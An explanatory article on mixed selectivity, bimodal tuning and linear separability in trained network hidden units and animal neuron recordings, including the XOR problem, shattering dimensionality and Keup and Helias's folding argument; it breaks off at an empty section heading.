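# Mixed selectivity and bimodal tuning in hidden units of trained neural networks

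## Selective units, tuning curves and linear separability

A unit in a neural network has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables, such as an object's colour and shape. It has bimodal tuning if its responses to the members of one class fall at two separate levels. The concept of mixed selectivity comes from neuroscience, where Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) made it prominent with recordings from monkeys in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) argued that a feed-forward network that learns to classify has to rearrange its data until a flat boundary can divide the classes, and that units with mixed selectivity and bimodal tuning necessarily accompany this rearrangement.

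### What a hidden unit computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's preactivation:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A nonlinear function then turns z into the activation, the number the unit passes on. Keup and Helias focus on the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive preactivations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Hidden units are those between the network's input and its output. For example, a hidden unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 has preactivation 1 and activation 1 when both inputs are 1, and preactivation −1 and activation 0 when both inputs are 0.

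The output layer of a classifier is a linear readout of the last hidden layer. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations and, in the simplest case of two classes, compares the sum with a threshold. The weighted sums in the hidden layers cannot make classification easier by themselves, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the original inputs, which the readout could compute directly. Any gain must come from the nonlinear function. Training does not change this function, so it can only change where in the data the function acts.

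### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, define types of selectivity for biological neurons, and the definitions apply unchanged to hidden units. A unit has pure selectivity if its response depends on only one variable. It has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several, which is linear if their effects combine additively and nonlinear if they combine non-additively. The variables have to be statistically independent. If every red object in an experiment were also a triangle, nobody could tell a response to red from a response to triangles.

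Two colours and two shapes give four stimuli, coded with c = 0 for blue, c = 1 for red, s = 0 for a circle and s = 1 for a triangle.

| Stimulus | (c, s) | Pure: c | Linear mixed: c + s | Nonlinear mixed: max(0, c + s − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction I | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

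The bottom row gives the interaction, I = r(0,0) + r(1,1) − r(0,1) − r(1,0), where r is the response. If the effects of colour and shape are additive, changing the shape changes the response by the same amount for blue and red objects, and I is zero. The unit in the last column, with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, responds only to red triangles, and its interaction is 1.

Recorded responses are noisy, so I is never exactly zero. Tye and colleagues describe the usual test, which starts by fitting a regression that predicts the response from c and s. A single coefficient that differs significantly from zero indicates pure selectivity, and several indicate linear mixed selectivity. The next step is to add nonlinear terms such as the product cs. If the larger model predicts held-out responses significantly better, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. With the four stimuli above, the coefficient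 of cs equals I.

Whether a unit counts as pure or mixed depends on which variables the experimenter picked. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which can be described as mixing two variables or as purely selective for praise. Similarly, a unit that responds to blue triangles and red circles mixes colour and shape nonlinearly, but it is purely selective for the variable "c differs from s", where c and s code colour and shape. Papers also use the term "mixed selectivity" differently. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) uses it only for the nonlinear kind, where the response cannot be predicted from the responses to individual variables.

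### Linear separability and the exclusive-or problem

Each column of the table gives the selectivity of one unit. Each row gives the response of the whole population to one stimulus, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Separability is a property of these points. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) treats the columns and rows as complementary views of the same activity.

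Two sets of points are linearly separable if some weights and a threshold t make the weighted sum of a point's coordinates greater than t for every point in one set and at most t for every point in the other. The boundary is a line for two units, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general.

The standard example of classes that are not linearly separable is exclusive-or, or XOR. The points (0,0) and (1,1) form the class "same", and (0,1) and (1,0) form the class "different". Suppose that some line did separate them, with "different" above the threshold. Then four inequalities would hold:

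- (0,0) is "same": 0 ≤ t
- (1,1) is "same": w₁ + w₂ ≤ t
- (1,0) is "different": w₁ > t
- (0,1) is "different": w₂ > t

Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first inequality means t is not negative, so 2t is at least t and w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the second inequality. Putting "same" above the threshold reverses the inequalities and leads to the same contradiction.

Adding more units does not make the classes linearly separable if all the units have pure or linear mixed selectivity. Every such unit has I = 0, so the population's response vectors satisfy r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(0,1) + r(1,0). These four points are therefore the corners of a parallelogram, however many units there are. One diagonal joins the two "same" points, the other joins the two "different" points, and they cross at their common midpoint. A hyperplane that separated the classes would need to have this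 midpoint on both of its sides, which is impossible.

Adding one nonlinear mixed unit, h = max(0, c + s − 1), as a third axis breaks the equality. The four points become (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), so the red triangle lies outside the plane of the other three and the points form a tetrahedron. The weighted sum c + s − 2h equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at these points, and a threshold of ½ separates "different" from "same". Fusi and colleagues and Tye and colleagues both use this construction to explain why a brain area might contain neurons that are hard to describe one at a time.

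### Dimensionality and shattering dimensionality

Fusi and colleagues define the dimensionality of a representation as the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to give the positions of all its points. The parallelogram has dimensionality 2 and the tetrahedron 3. They also give a formal version, the rank of the matrix whose columns are the response vectors, but in small populations this rank can exceed the dimensionality. Three units that respond as c, s and 1 − s place the four stimuli on a flat rectangle, but the matrix has rank 3, the same as for the tetrahedron. Subtracting each unit's mean response removes the offset from the origin and reduces the rectangle's rank to 2. Noise is a worse problem because it pushes the points slightly off their plane and inflates the rank, and a readout that relies on this displacement in one set of trials will fail on the next.

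Tye and colleagues write that pure and linear mixed selectivity give a dimensionality equal to the number of variables, which is right for variables with two values. With more values the maximum is higher, because a purely selective unit can respond nonlinearly to its one variable. For two variables with k values each, Fusi and colleagues put the limit for pure selectivity at 2k − 2, not counting the offset. Four colours and four shapes make 16 stimuli, which purely selective units can spread over at most 6 dimensions. Nonlinear mixing can reach 15 if the units are diverse enough, since units that all respond to the same combination, such as red triangles, together add only one dimension.

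Dimensionality matters to a readout because it limits the number of ways in which a hyperplane can divide the points. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) contains a proof that m points in n dimensions admit at most

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

linearly separable two-way labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Four points in a plane therefore admit at most 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the corners of a square the two missing ones are XOR and XOR with the labels exchanged. In three dimensions the bound rises to 16, which is all of them. This agrees with a general result in the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024): in d dimensions, hyperplanes can realise every labelling of d + 1 suitably placed points, and never every labelling of d + 2. Machine-learning researchers call this "shattering" the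 points.

Few labellings of four points are linearly inseparable, as XOR is, but the proportion rises quickly with more variables. At most 128 of the 256 labellings of eight points in three dimensions are linearly separable. The number is lower for the eight corners of a cube, which three purely selective units produce when they encode three binary variables. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points reach the maximum only when they are in general position, and the four corners of each cube face lie in one plane.

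Shattering dimensionality is the share of all two-way groupings of the experimental conditions that a linear readout can separate. In practice, researchers usually train readouts on noisy data and average their accuracy. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, define it as the mean accuracy over all balanced groupings, which split the conditions into two equal halves. There are 35 balanced groupings of eight conditions and three of four conditions (colour, shape and XOR). If the four conditions form a flat square, a readout might decode colour and shape perfectly and XOR at the chance level of 50 percent, which would give a mean of 83 percent. A linear readout can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of the same square, or 88 percent, so figures from different papers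 are comparable only if they use the same definition.

A network can solve a single task without high shattering dimensionality. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) compares two model populations that can both solve an XOR of colour and shape. In one, each unit has random sensitivities to colour, to shape and to their interaction, and a readout can decode all three. In the other, the units are strongly selective for the interaction only, so a readout can decode XOR but neither colour nor shape. This second population therefore has low shattering dimensionality, although all its units have nonlinear mixed selectivity. A trained classifier needs its own classes to be separable, but it may or may not keep other groupings separable, so the two properties need separate evidence.

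### Two meanings of "tuning curve"

In neuroscience, a tuning curve is a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus (Butts and Goldman, 2006, *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*). Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, cite the classic case, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed edges to cats and found neurons in the visual cortex whose firing depends on the orientation of the edge, along a bell-shaped curve. From here on, we call tuning curves "response curves".

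Keup and Helias use "tuning curve" differently, to mean the histogram of a unit's preactivations over all inputs of one class. "Class histogram" is a less confusing name. Bimodal tuning means that a class histogram has two peaks with a gap between them. They prefer preactivations to activations because a ReLU maps every negative value to zero, which would hide the shape of the histogram below zero.

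Neuroscience has something similar to the class histogram, which is the distribution of a neuron's responses when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. Butts and Goldman distinguish this distribution from the response curve it surrounds. Its spread comes partly from noise in the neuron. An ordinary hidden unit always has the same activation for the same input, so the spread in a class histogram comes entirely from differences among the inputs in the class.

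A response curve shows only the mean, which can completely hide a bimodal histogram. For the unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, the two "same" inputs give preactivations of −1 and 1, and the two "different" inputs both give 0. The two class histograms do not overlap, but both have a mean of 0, so the mean preactivation plotted against class is a flat line, which neuroscientists often describe as a lack of tuning.

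A unit's class histogram can have two peaks when its response curve does not, and vice versa. For example, a stimulus might vary along a single line and fall into three clusters, at x = −2, 0 and 2, with the two outer clusters in class A and the middle one in class B. A ReLU unit with weight 1 and bias 0 has a response curve that stays at zero up to the origin and then rises, with no peak in the middle of the range. Its class histogram for A still has two peaks, at −2 and 2, with class B between them. If a unit's response curve instead has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, with a valley between them, every member of A produces the same high response, so the class histogram for A has a single peak. The class histogram depends on which stimuli the class contains as well as how the unit responds to them.

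Even a connected class can produce a response histogram with two peaks. Butts and Goldman point out that the number of stimuli that produce a given response grows with the reciprocal of the slope of the response curve, so responses pile up where the curve is flat. A cosine-shaped curve is flat at its top and bottom. If the stimuli cover all directions θ evenly, about 14 percent of the responses fall in the highest twentieth of the range, another 14 percent in the lowest twentieth, and only 3 percent in the middle twentieth. Any unit with inputs cos θ and sin θ and at least one nonzero weight has a cosine-shaped preactivation, so its histogram is bimodal even before training.

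The position of the gap matters too. If the bias of the XOR unit changes from −1 to 0, its preactivations become 0 and 2 for "same" and 1 for "different". The histogram is just as bimodal, but no preactivation is negative, so the ReLU leaves them all unchanged. The unit now has linear mixed selectivity and does not help the readout. Accordingly, Keup and Helias predict a dip close to zero.

Their use of "mixed selectivity" also differs from the neuroscientists'. They mean a unit that responds weakly to one class, and strongly to some members of another class but not at all to others, so it mixes classes. The ReLU unit on the line fits that description. By the definitions of Tye and colleagues, it is purely selective, because x is the only variable. It still makes the classes separable. With h = max(0, x), the sum 2h − x equals 2, 0 and 2 for the three clusters, so a threshold of 1 divides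 A from B. Separability therefore does not always require a mixture of independent stimulus variables, though XOR does, because a combination of two variables defines its classes.

There is also a general reason to doubt that linear separability determines how single units behave. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning of the units determines the arrangement of points in activity space, but many differently tuned populations can produce the same arrangement. Rotating all the points of a separable representation, and the readout weights with them, leaves the classification unchanged but alters the selectivity of individual units. If mixed selectivity and bimodal tuning must appear, it has to be because of how layers of ReLU-like units produce separability.

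Finding mixed selectivity and bimodal tuning in a trained network would not show that they appear because the network makes its classes separable. Tye and colleagues remark that mixed selectivity is almost unavoidable in any unit that sums inputs carrying different signals, and the cosine example shows that a bimodal histogram can come from the shape of the data. It also matters whether the two properties appear at the point in training, and in the layers, where the network makes its classes separable.

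## Recordings from animals

Recordings from monkeys, rats and mice provide good evidence that mixed selectivity occurs together with high dimensionality. They provide weaker evidence about why neurons mix variables, and almost none about bimodal tuning.

### Memory for object sequences in monkeys

Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to short-term memory and planning. On each trial, the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, with a delay after each. In the recognition task, it then saw another sequence and reported whether this matched the first. In the recall task, it saw several objects together and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The four objects form 12 ordered pairs, so there are 24 conditions across the two tasks.

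Some neurons had a preference for one variable, such as firing more in the recall task regardless of the objects shown. Rigotti and colleagues removed these preferences from the data by adding noise until a neuron's mean activity over all recall conditions equalled its mean over all recognition conditions. They could still decode the task from the population, and the same was true of the other variables. The remaining information was in the neurons' responses to combinations of variables. For instance, a neuron might fire more for recall than for recognition after one sequence of objects, and less after another.

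Decoding of this kind does not make the two tasks linearly separable. If every neuron has the same mean response in both tasks, so does every weighted sum of neurons, and no threshold can put all the recall conditions on one side and all the recognition conditions on the other. A decoder must either make some errors or first identify the combination and then look up its task.

Rigotti and colleagues assessed separability in a different analysis, using the original responses. Two labels can be assigned to 24 conditions in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. They estimated how many of these labellings a linear classifier could implement, and inferred the dimensionality from that number, which rises steeply with each added dimension. Purely selective neurons can spread the conditions over at most seven dimensions, one for the task and three for each position in the sequence. In seven dimensions,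 a linear classifier can implement at most 781,312 labellings of 24 points, less than 5 percent of the total. The prefrontal responses far exceeded the limit for pure selectivity and came close to the maximum. To get that close, Rigotti and colleagues had to add artificial neurons, made by relabelling the objects in the data from real ones. The estimate therefore assumes that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

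On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed because the nonlinear part of the mixing, which provides the extra dimensions, had weakened. A decoder could still identify the objects from the activity on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply failed to see or remember them.

This is a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues favour the explanation that the readout fails because the dimensions it needs are missing, but there are at least two others. A lapse of attention could reduce the dimensionality and separately cause the mistake. Alternatively, the responses may just have been noisier on error trials. Interactions between variables are usually smaller than the effects of the variables themselves, so a general rise in noise could hide the interactions from a classifier and leave the objects decodable. Showing that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions would require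 removing those dimensions and leaving everything else intact, which a recording cannot do.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice, using a task that does require nonlinear mixing. The rewarded turn direction depended on the exclusive-or (XOR) of a sample cue and a later test cue. The analysis compared correct and error trials with identical cues, on which the mice turned in opposite directions. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, the XOR information per cell was 86 percent lower on error trials. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex. Errors were scattered among correct trials and took about as long, so the mice were probably still engaged. However, they might have misremembered the sample cue, which would disrupt both the XOR signal and the turn.

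Nonlinear mixing can also make a readout harder. In *Mixed selectivity morphs population codes in prefrontal cortex*, Parthasarathy, Herikstad and colleagues (2017) had monkeys remember a location while a distractor appeared partway through the delay. The lateral prefrontal cortex kept the information but reorganised it into a different pattern of activity, so a decoder fitted before the distractor no longer worked well after it. Mixed-selective neurons were responsible for the reorganisation, which was present when the researchers analysed these neurons alone and absent when they excluded them. Locations can thus be linearly separable both before and after the distractor but require a different hyperplane each time.

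### Specialised groups of neurons

An area has categorical selectivity if its neurons form distinct groups, with similar response profiles within each group. This doesn't depend on whether the neurons mix variables. All the neurons in a group can share one mixed profile, and an area without groups can still contain purely selective neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex responded only to number or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations.

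*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports distinct groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats performing a task that combined perceptual and reward-based decisions. A clustering analysis sorted the neurons by their response profiles, and each group's profile matched one quantity in a simple model of choice, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper brain structure, encoded a single quantity, integrated value. This match between anatomy and function would be surprising if each neuron's responses were a random mixture of variables.

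Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) came to the opposite conclusion about a different area, the posterior parietal cortex, in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. Their rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. If neurons come in types, each neuron's profile should point in nearly the same direction as the profiles most similar to it. The researchers compared the angles between these profiles with those expected from random directions, and found no sign of types.

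The two experiments differ in brain area, task and statistical test, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, avoided this problem by applying one test to many areas of the mouse cortex during one task. *Nature* published the study in July 2026 as "Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy". The preprint uses 13,733 neurons from 43 regions, while a SciTechDaily news article on the published version, *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, reports more than 14,000 neurons.

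The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. A stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. In some blocks of trials, 80 percent of the stimuli appear on the left, and in others 80 percent are on the right. Posani and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a regression on eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. The coefficients are the neuron's coordinates in an eight-dimensional space.

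The test for groups has three steps:

1. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the neurons of a region into clusters.
2. The silhouette score measures how close each neuron is to its own cluster compared with the nearest other one.
3. The researchers repeat both steps on artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian cloud with the same mean, covariance and number of points, and check whether the real score is higher.

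The comparison in the third step is essential because k-means will divide any cloud of points into clusters. In the primary visual cortex, some of the apparent groups also showed up in the artificial data.

Only three regions passed the test after correction for multiple comparisons: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The evidence for clusters weakened from sensory to cognitive regions (rank correlation −0.63). When the researchers pooled neurons from different regions, clusters reappeared in the somatomotor and medial parts of the cortex and in the cortex as a whole, but not in the prefrontal part.

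In the preprint, the variables that mattered most for the clusters in the primary visual cortex were the block, whisking, contrast and choice. Only contrast is a property of the image, which fits poorly with SciTechDaily's explanation of the exception, that neurons in early visual areas have more defined sensory roles. Posani and colleagues suggest that the area inherits its groups from separate streams of input, which later areas then mix.

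The result for the other regions is also more limited than the headlines suggest. The test needs at least 50 neurons that the regression fits well, and only about 20 of the 43 regions had enough. A region where the test finds no clusters may still contain weak ones that a larger sample would reveal. The test also does not count specialised neurons, so finding no clusters does not show that most neurons in the region are generalists. Columbia University presented the finding that way in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*.

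The study also does not refute Hirokawa and colleagues. One orbitofrontal region was large enough to test for clustering and did not pass, but confidence and integrated value were not among the eight variables. The regression may miss groups based on variables it does not include. *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, The Transmitter's news report on the preprint, quotes a similar reservation from Stefano Fusi, a senior author on the preprint, who thinks neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The report also cites work by Benjamin Hayden's team in which a diverse population of neurons took part in risky choices, with no separate group of value neurons. For now, the evidence favours unclustered responses in most of the mouse cortex during this one task, with the rat orbitofrontal cortex as an unresolved exception.

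### Clustering limits dimensionality

Clustering affects separability because neurons with identical profiles add no new dimensions. If a population consists of k perfectly tight clusters, its responses span at most k dimensions, however many conditions are tested, while looser clusters allow more dimensions.

Posani and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio. It is computed from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the condition means along their principal axes:

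participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, and variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis. For randomly placed clusters, the researchers derived a maximum that depends on the number of conditions M, the number of clusters k and the spread σ within clusters:

maximum ratio = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

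With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters, the maximum is 3.0. It rises to 7.8 if σ = 1.

In the recordings, the participation ratio was lower in regions with stronger clustering (a rank correlation of −0.75) and higher in cognitive regions than in sensory ones (0.75). The first relationship is partly mathematical, because the formula sets a maximum ratio that falls as the clusters tighten. The measured ratios were also close to this maximum, which the formula does not require. A regression of the measured ratios on the predicted maxima had a slope of 1.03, with a standard error of 0.28.

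Shattering dimensionality hardly varied, staying at about 0.9 or higher in almost all regions, including those with clusters. This is consistent with the differences in the participation ratio, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Four points close to a line have a participation ratio near 1, but small displacements off the line can still make every grouping separable if the noise is low enough. An essay in The Transmitter also points out that the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another.

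The figure of 0.9 needs two qualifications. First, Posani and colleagues counted a grouping as separable if a linear classifier reached 65 percent accuracy on held-out trials, where chance is 50 percent. This is much less reliable than the separation a trained classifier needs.

They also merged any two conditions that a classifier could not tell apart, and measured shattering only on the conditions that remained. The number remaining ranged from 5 in one somatosensory region to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. Five conditions allow 15 two-way groupings and 16 allow 32,767, so the same score can represent very different numbers of groupings. A region can score close to 1 even if it distinguishes only a few of the task's conditions.

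Posani and colleagues note that random nonlinear connections are enough to produce high shattering dimensionality, so it need not result from learning. They add that a feed-forward network needs it in the last layer for its outputs to implement many functions, but not necessarily in earlier layers.

### Generalisation and flexible readout

The drawback of high dimensionality is that if every condition has its own unrelated pattern, a readout trained on some conditions cannot generalize to the others. Suppose each of the four coloured shapes activates its own neuron. A readout trained to tell red from blue on circles puts weight on the red-circle and blue-circle neurons. Neither responds to triangles, so the readout performs at chance on them.

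In *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise between generalisation and high dimensionality. Monkeys learned which response to make to each of four images and whether the correct response would bring a reward. These rules switched between two contexts without any signal, so the monkeys had to infer the current context. This gave eight conditions. The researchers trained a decoder for a variable on some of the conditions and measured its accuracy on the rest, which they call cross-condition generalisation performance. In the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the hidden context and other task variables generalised, while shattering dimensionality remained high.

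A population of neurons can support generalisation and still make every grouping of stimuli separable, because separability needs only a small amount of nonlinear mixing. Suppose three neurons respond to red and blue triangles and circles as c, s and ε·cs, where c is 1 for red and 0 for blue, s is 1 for a triangle and 0 for a circle, and ε sets the strength of the nonlinear neuron. With ε = 1, a readout that learns colour on triangles, with its boundary halfway between the red and the blue triangle, places the red circle exactly on the boundary. With ε = 0.2, it classifies both circles correctly. XOR is still separable for any ε above zero, but the gap between its classes shrinks from 0.41 at ε = 1 to 0.10 at ε = 0.2, compared with at least 1 for colour. Weakening the nonlinear neuron therefore improves generalisation but makes a readout that relies on the interaction more sensitive to noise.

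In a recording or a trained network, a population can perform XOR even if its units look almost purely selective or additive, because the interaction that XOR depends on may be a small part of each unit's response.

The number task in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* shows that the balance can shift during a trial. Neural activity first encoded number values together with details such as their order. It then encoded the decision, "same" or "different", in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the numbers and generalised to new pairs.

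### Mixing as protection against noise

Neurons might also mix variables nonlinearly for a reason unrelated to linear separability. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) proposed in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixing protects information against noise. In many cases, they found, it led to orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure selectivity with the same number of spikes. (They count additive mixing as pure.)

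The advantage comes from the distances between responses. In a pure code for colour and shape, each stimulus activates two neurons, one for its colour and one for its shape. In a fully mixed code, each stimulus activates one neuron for its combination of colour and shape. Suppose both codes have the same total squared activity, E, so that each active neuron has an activity of √(E/2) in the pure code and √E in the mixed code. In both codes, changing the colour switches one neuron off and another on. This moves the response by √E in the pure code and √(2E) in the mixed code.

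When neurons are noisy, this difference in distance produces a much larger difference in error rates. If the noise in each neuron is Gaussian with a standard deviation of √E/6, the best decoder confuses the two stimuli 0.13 percent of the time with the pure code and 0.0011 percent of the time with the mixed code, or about 120 times less often.

The mixed code needs more neurons than the pure code. For ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 100, one for each combination, instead of 20. The mixed code's errors are also less predictable, because every other stimulus is equally far from the correct one. In the pure code, the most likely error gets only one feature wrong.

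Johnston and colleagues also presented recordings in which neurons mixed variables nonlinearly even though the mixing did not enable useful linear decoding. If that is right, nonlinear mixing in a brain area is weak evidence that the area needs it to separate classes. The class-separation and noise explanations both predict more errors when mixing weakens, so the error trials of Rigotti and colleagues do not favor one over the other. The noise explanation is less relevant to artificial networks, whose hidden units usually have no noise.

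### The missing test of bimodal tuning

No published recording study appears to have tested whether neurons have bimodal class histograms. Such a test would sort the stimuli of one class into groups, while the cluster analyses described above sort neurons.

Many neurons in the visual cortex have response curves with two peaks. They respond to a bar moving in either of two opposite directions, and hardly at all to directions in between. These curves do not fill the gap, because a class made up of those two directions would have a histogram with only one peak, as with the clusters on a line.

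Existing data sets are mostly too small for a direct test. Rigotti and colleagues used 24 conditions, 12 for each task, and Posani and colleagues used 16, eight for each value of a variable. A histogram of eight or 12 mean responses can have a gap by chance.

Pooling individual trials gives more data but adds noise, which can fill in a real gap between two groups of responses. Suppose that half of the stimuli in a class evoke four spikes on average and the other half ten, with Poisson variability, as is typical in models of neurons. The histogram of single trials then has only one peak, at four. Averaging 16 repeats of each stimulus reduces the standard deviation of the noise to between 0.5 and 0.8 spikes and makes the two groups visible again.

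Firing rates have the same drawback as ReLU activations, because they cannot fall below zero. A neuron that receives strong inhibition from some stimuli and weak inhibition from others is silent for both. The closest equivalent of a preactivation is the voltage inside the cell, which is harder to record than spikes, especially for many stimuli.

A proper test would therefore use many different stimuli in each class, repeat each one several times, and examine the distribution of mean responses within a class. It would also need to compare animals before and after they learn the classes, because some stimuli produce two peaks without any learning. The gap between the two peaks should lie near the neuron's threshold, which corresponds to the zero point where Keup and Helias expect the gap in a hidden unit.

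## The geometric argument linking separability to bimodal tuning

Hidden units are easier to test than neurons because their preactivations are noise-free and available for every input. Keup and Helias derive what to look for from the geometry of a single layer. They deliberately omit most of the mathematics to focus on intuition, but small examples are enough to check most of the steps.

### How a layer folds its data

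In the earlier example, class A has clusters at x = −2 and x = 2, and class B has one at x = 0, so no threshold on x separates the classes.

A layer's weights and biases form an affine map, which cannot by itself make linearly inseparable classes separable. But it can stretch, rotate and shift the data, which determines where the nonlinear function acts. Keup and Helias compare this to positioning a piece of metal on an anvil.

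The inputs that give a unit a preactivation of zero form a hyperplane, the folding edge. The ReLU leaves points on the positive side where they are and pushes points on the negative side straight onto the hyperplane. A unit that moves a point with preactivation −1 also moves every point with a lower preactivation, so it cannot move the middle cluster, B, without also moving an A cluster. A single unit therefore cannot separate the three clusters. With z = x, for example, the activations are 0, 0 and 2, so the left-hand A cluster lands on B. Other weights and biases either keep the order A, B, A or merge clusters in some other way.

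A second unit solves the problem. Let z₁ = x + 3 and z₂ = x:

| Cluster | x | Preactivations (z₁, z₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| A | 2 | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 |

The preactivations lie on a straight line in a plane, leaving one dimension unused. The second unit's ReLU moves the left-hand cluster from (1, −2) to (1, 0). This time the cluster stays separate from B, because the two still differ in h₁. The data now form a bent line with B at the corner, so a straight cut, such as the readout h₁ − 2h₂ with a threshold of 2, can separate B from the other clusters. This operation, which Keup and Helias call folding, bends the data into an unused dimension without merging any points.

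How the ReLU bends the data depends on the angle between the data and the unit's axis, which is 45 degrees in the example. At 0 degrees, the data would extend along the axis itself, and the ReLU would map the whole negative half to one point. At 90 degrees, every input would have the same preactivation, so the data would stay straight.

In more dimensions, the folding edge has one dimension fewer than the data, so a sheet folds along a line and a solid along a plane. Each later layer folds the already folded data, so the number of edges can grow exponentially with the number of folds, as in origami. A smooth activation function produces a rounded bend instead of a sharp edge, which makes no qualitative difference to a readout.

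### The prediction

The second unit in the example has both properties that Keup and Helias predict: mixed selectivity, in their sense, and bimodal tuning. Class B lies at the unit's folding edge, and class A has one group of inputs on each side. The histogram for A therefore has a gap around zero, where the histogram for B peaks.

The prediction applies only to hidden units. An output unit that reads from a folded layer can respond to a single class, as h₁ − 2h₂ does in the example, so highly selective output units would not be evidence against the prediction.

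Keup and Helias expect two other signs of folding. The activations should have more dimensions than the preactivations, as when the straight line in the example becomes bent. The angle between a folding unit's axis and the data should be between 0 and 90 degrees. This angle would be most informative in very wide layers, where random angles cluster near 90 degrees and a smaller one would suggest that training had changed it.

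They also expect bimodal tuning to increase with each layer up to the one with the most dimensions. It should then decrease if later layers compress the data, because pressing a folded sheet back into fewer dimensions can destroy the separability that the folds created.

### XOR as a fold

A well-known network computes XOR with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output h₁ − 2h₂. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2017) takes it from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

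| Input (x, y) | Class | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | same | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both units depend only on the sum x + y, so the weights place the four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 1 and 2. The two "different" inputs coincide at 1, which is harmless because they belong to the same class, and one "same" input lies on either side. This is the same problem as the cluster problem, and the network solves it with the same fold.

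In the columns for z₁ and z₂, the "same" class has an equally wide gap for both units, with "different" in the middle. As predicted, only h₂ has its folding edge inside the gap. h₁ folds nothing because no input gives it a negative preactivation.

The network still needs h₁ because h₂, the only other hidden unit, is 0 for both "different" inputs and for (0, 0). A unit can therefore be essential without folding anything, by preserving a distinction that the fold would erase.

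The fold works for any edge strictly inside the gap of the "same" class. With h₂ = max(0, x + y − t), where t sets the edge's position, the unit helps with XOR only if the interaction I is nonzero. I equals t for t between 0 and 1, 2 − t for t between 1 and 2, and zero everywhere else, so it is greatest when the edge is in the centre of the gap. At t = 0.5, the "different" inputs have a preactivation of 0.5 and the interaction is half its maximum, but the classes are still separable. The gap therefore has to contain zero, but the "different" class can peak away from zero.

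### One class surrounding another

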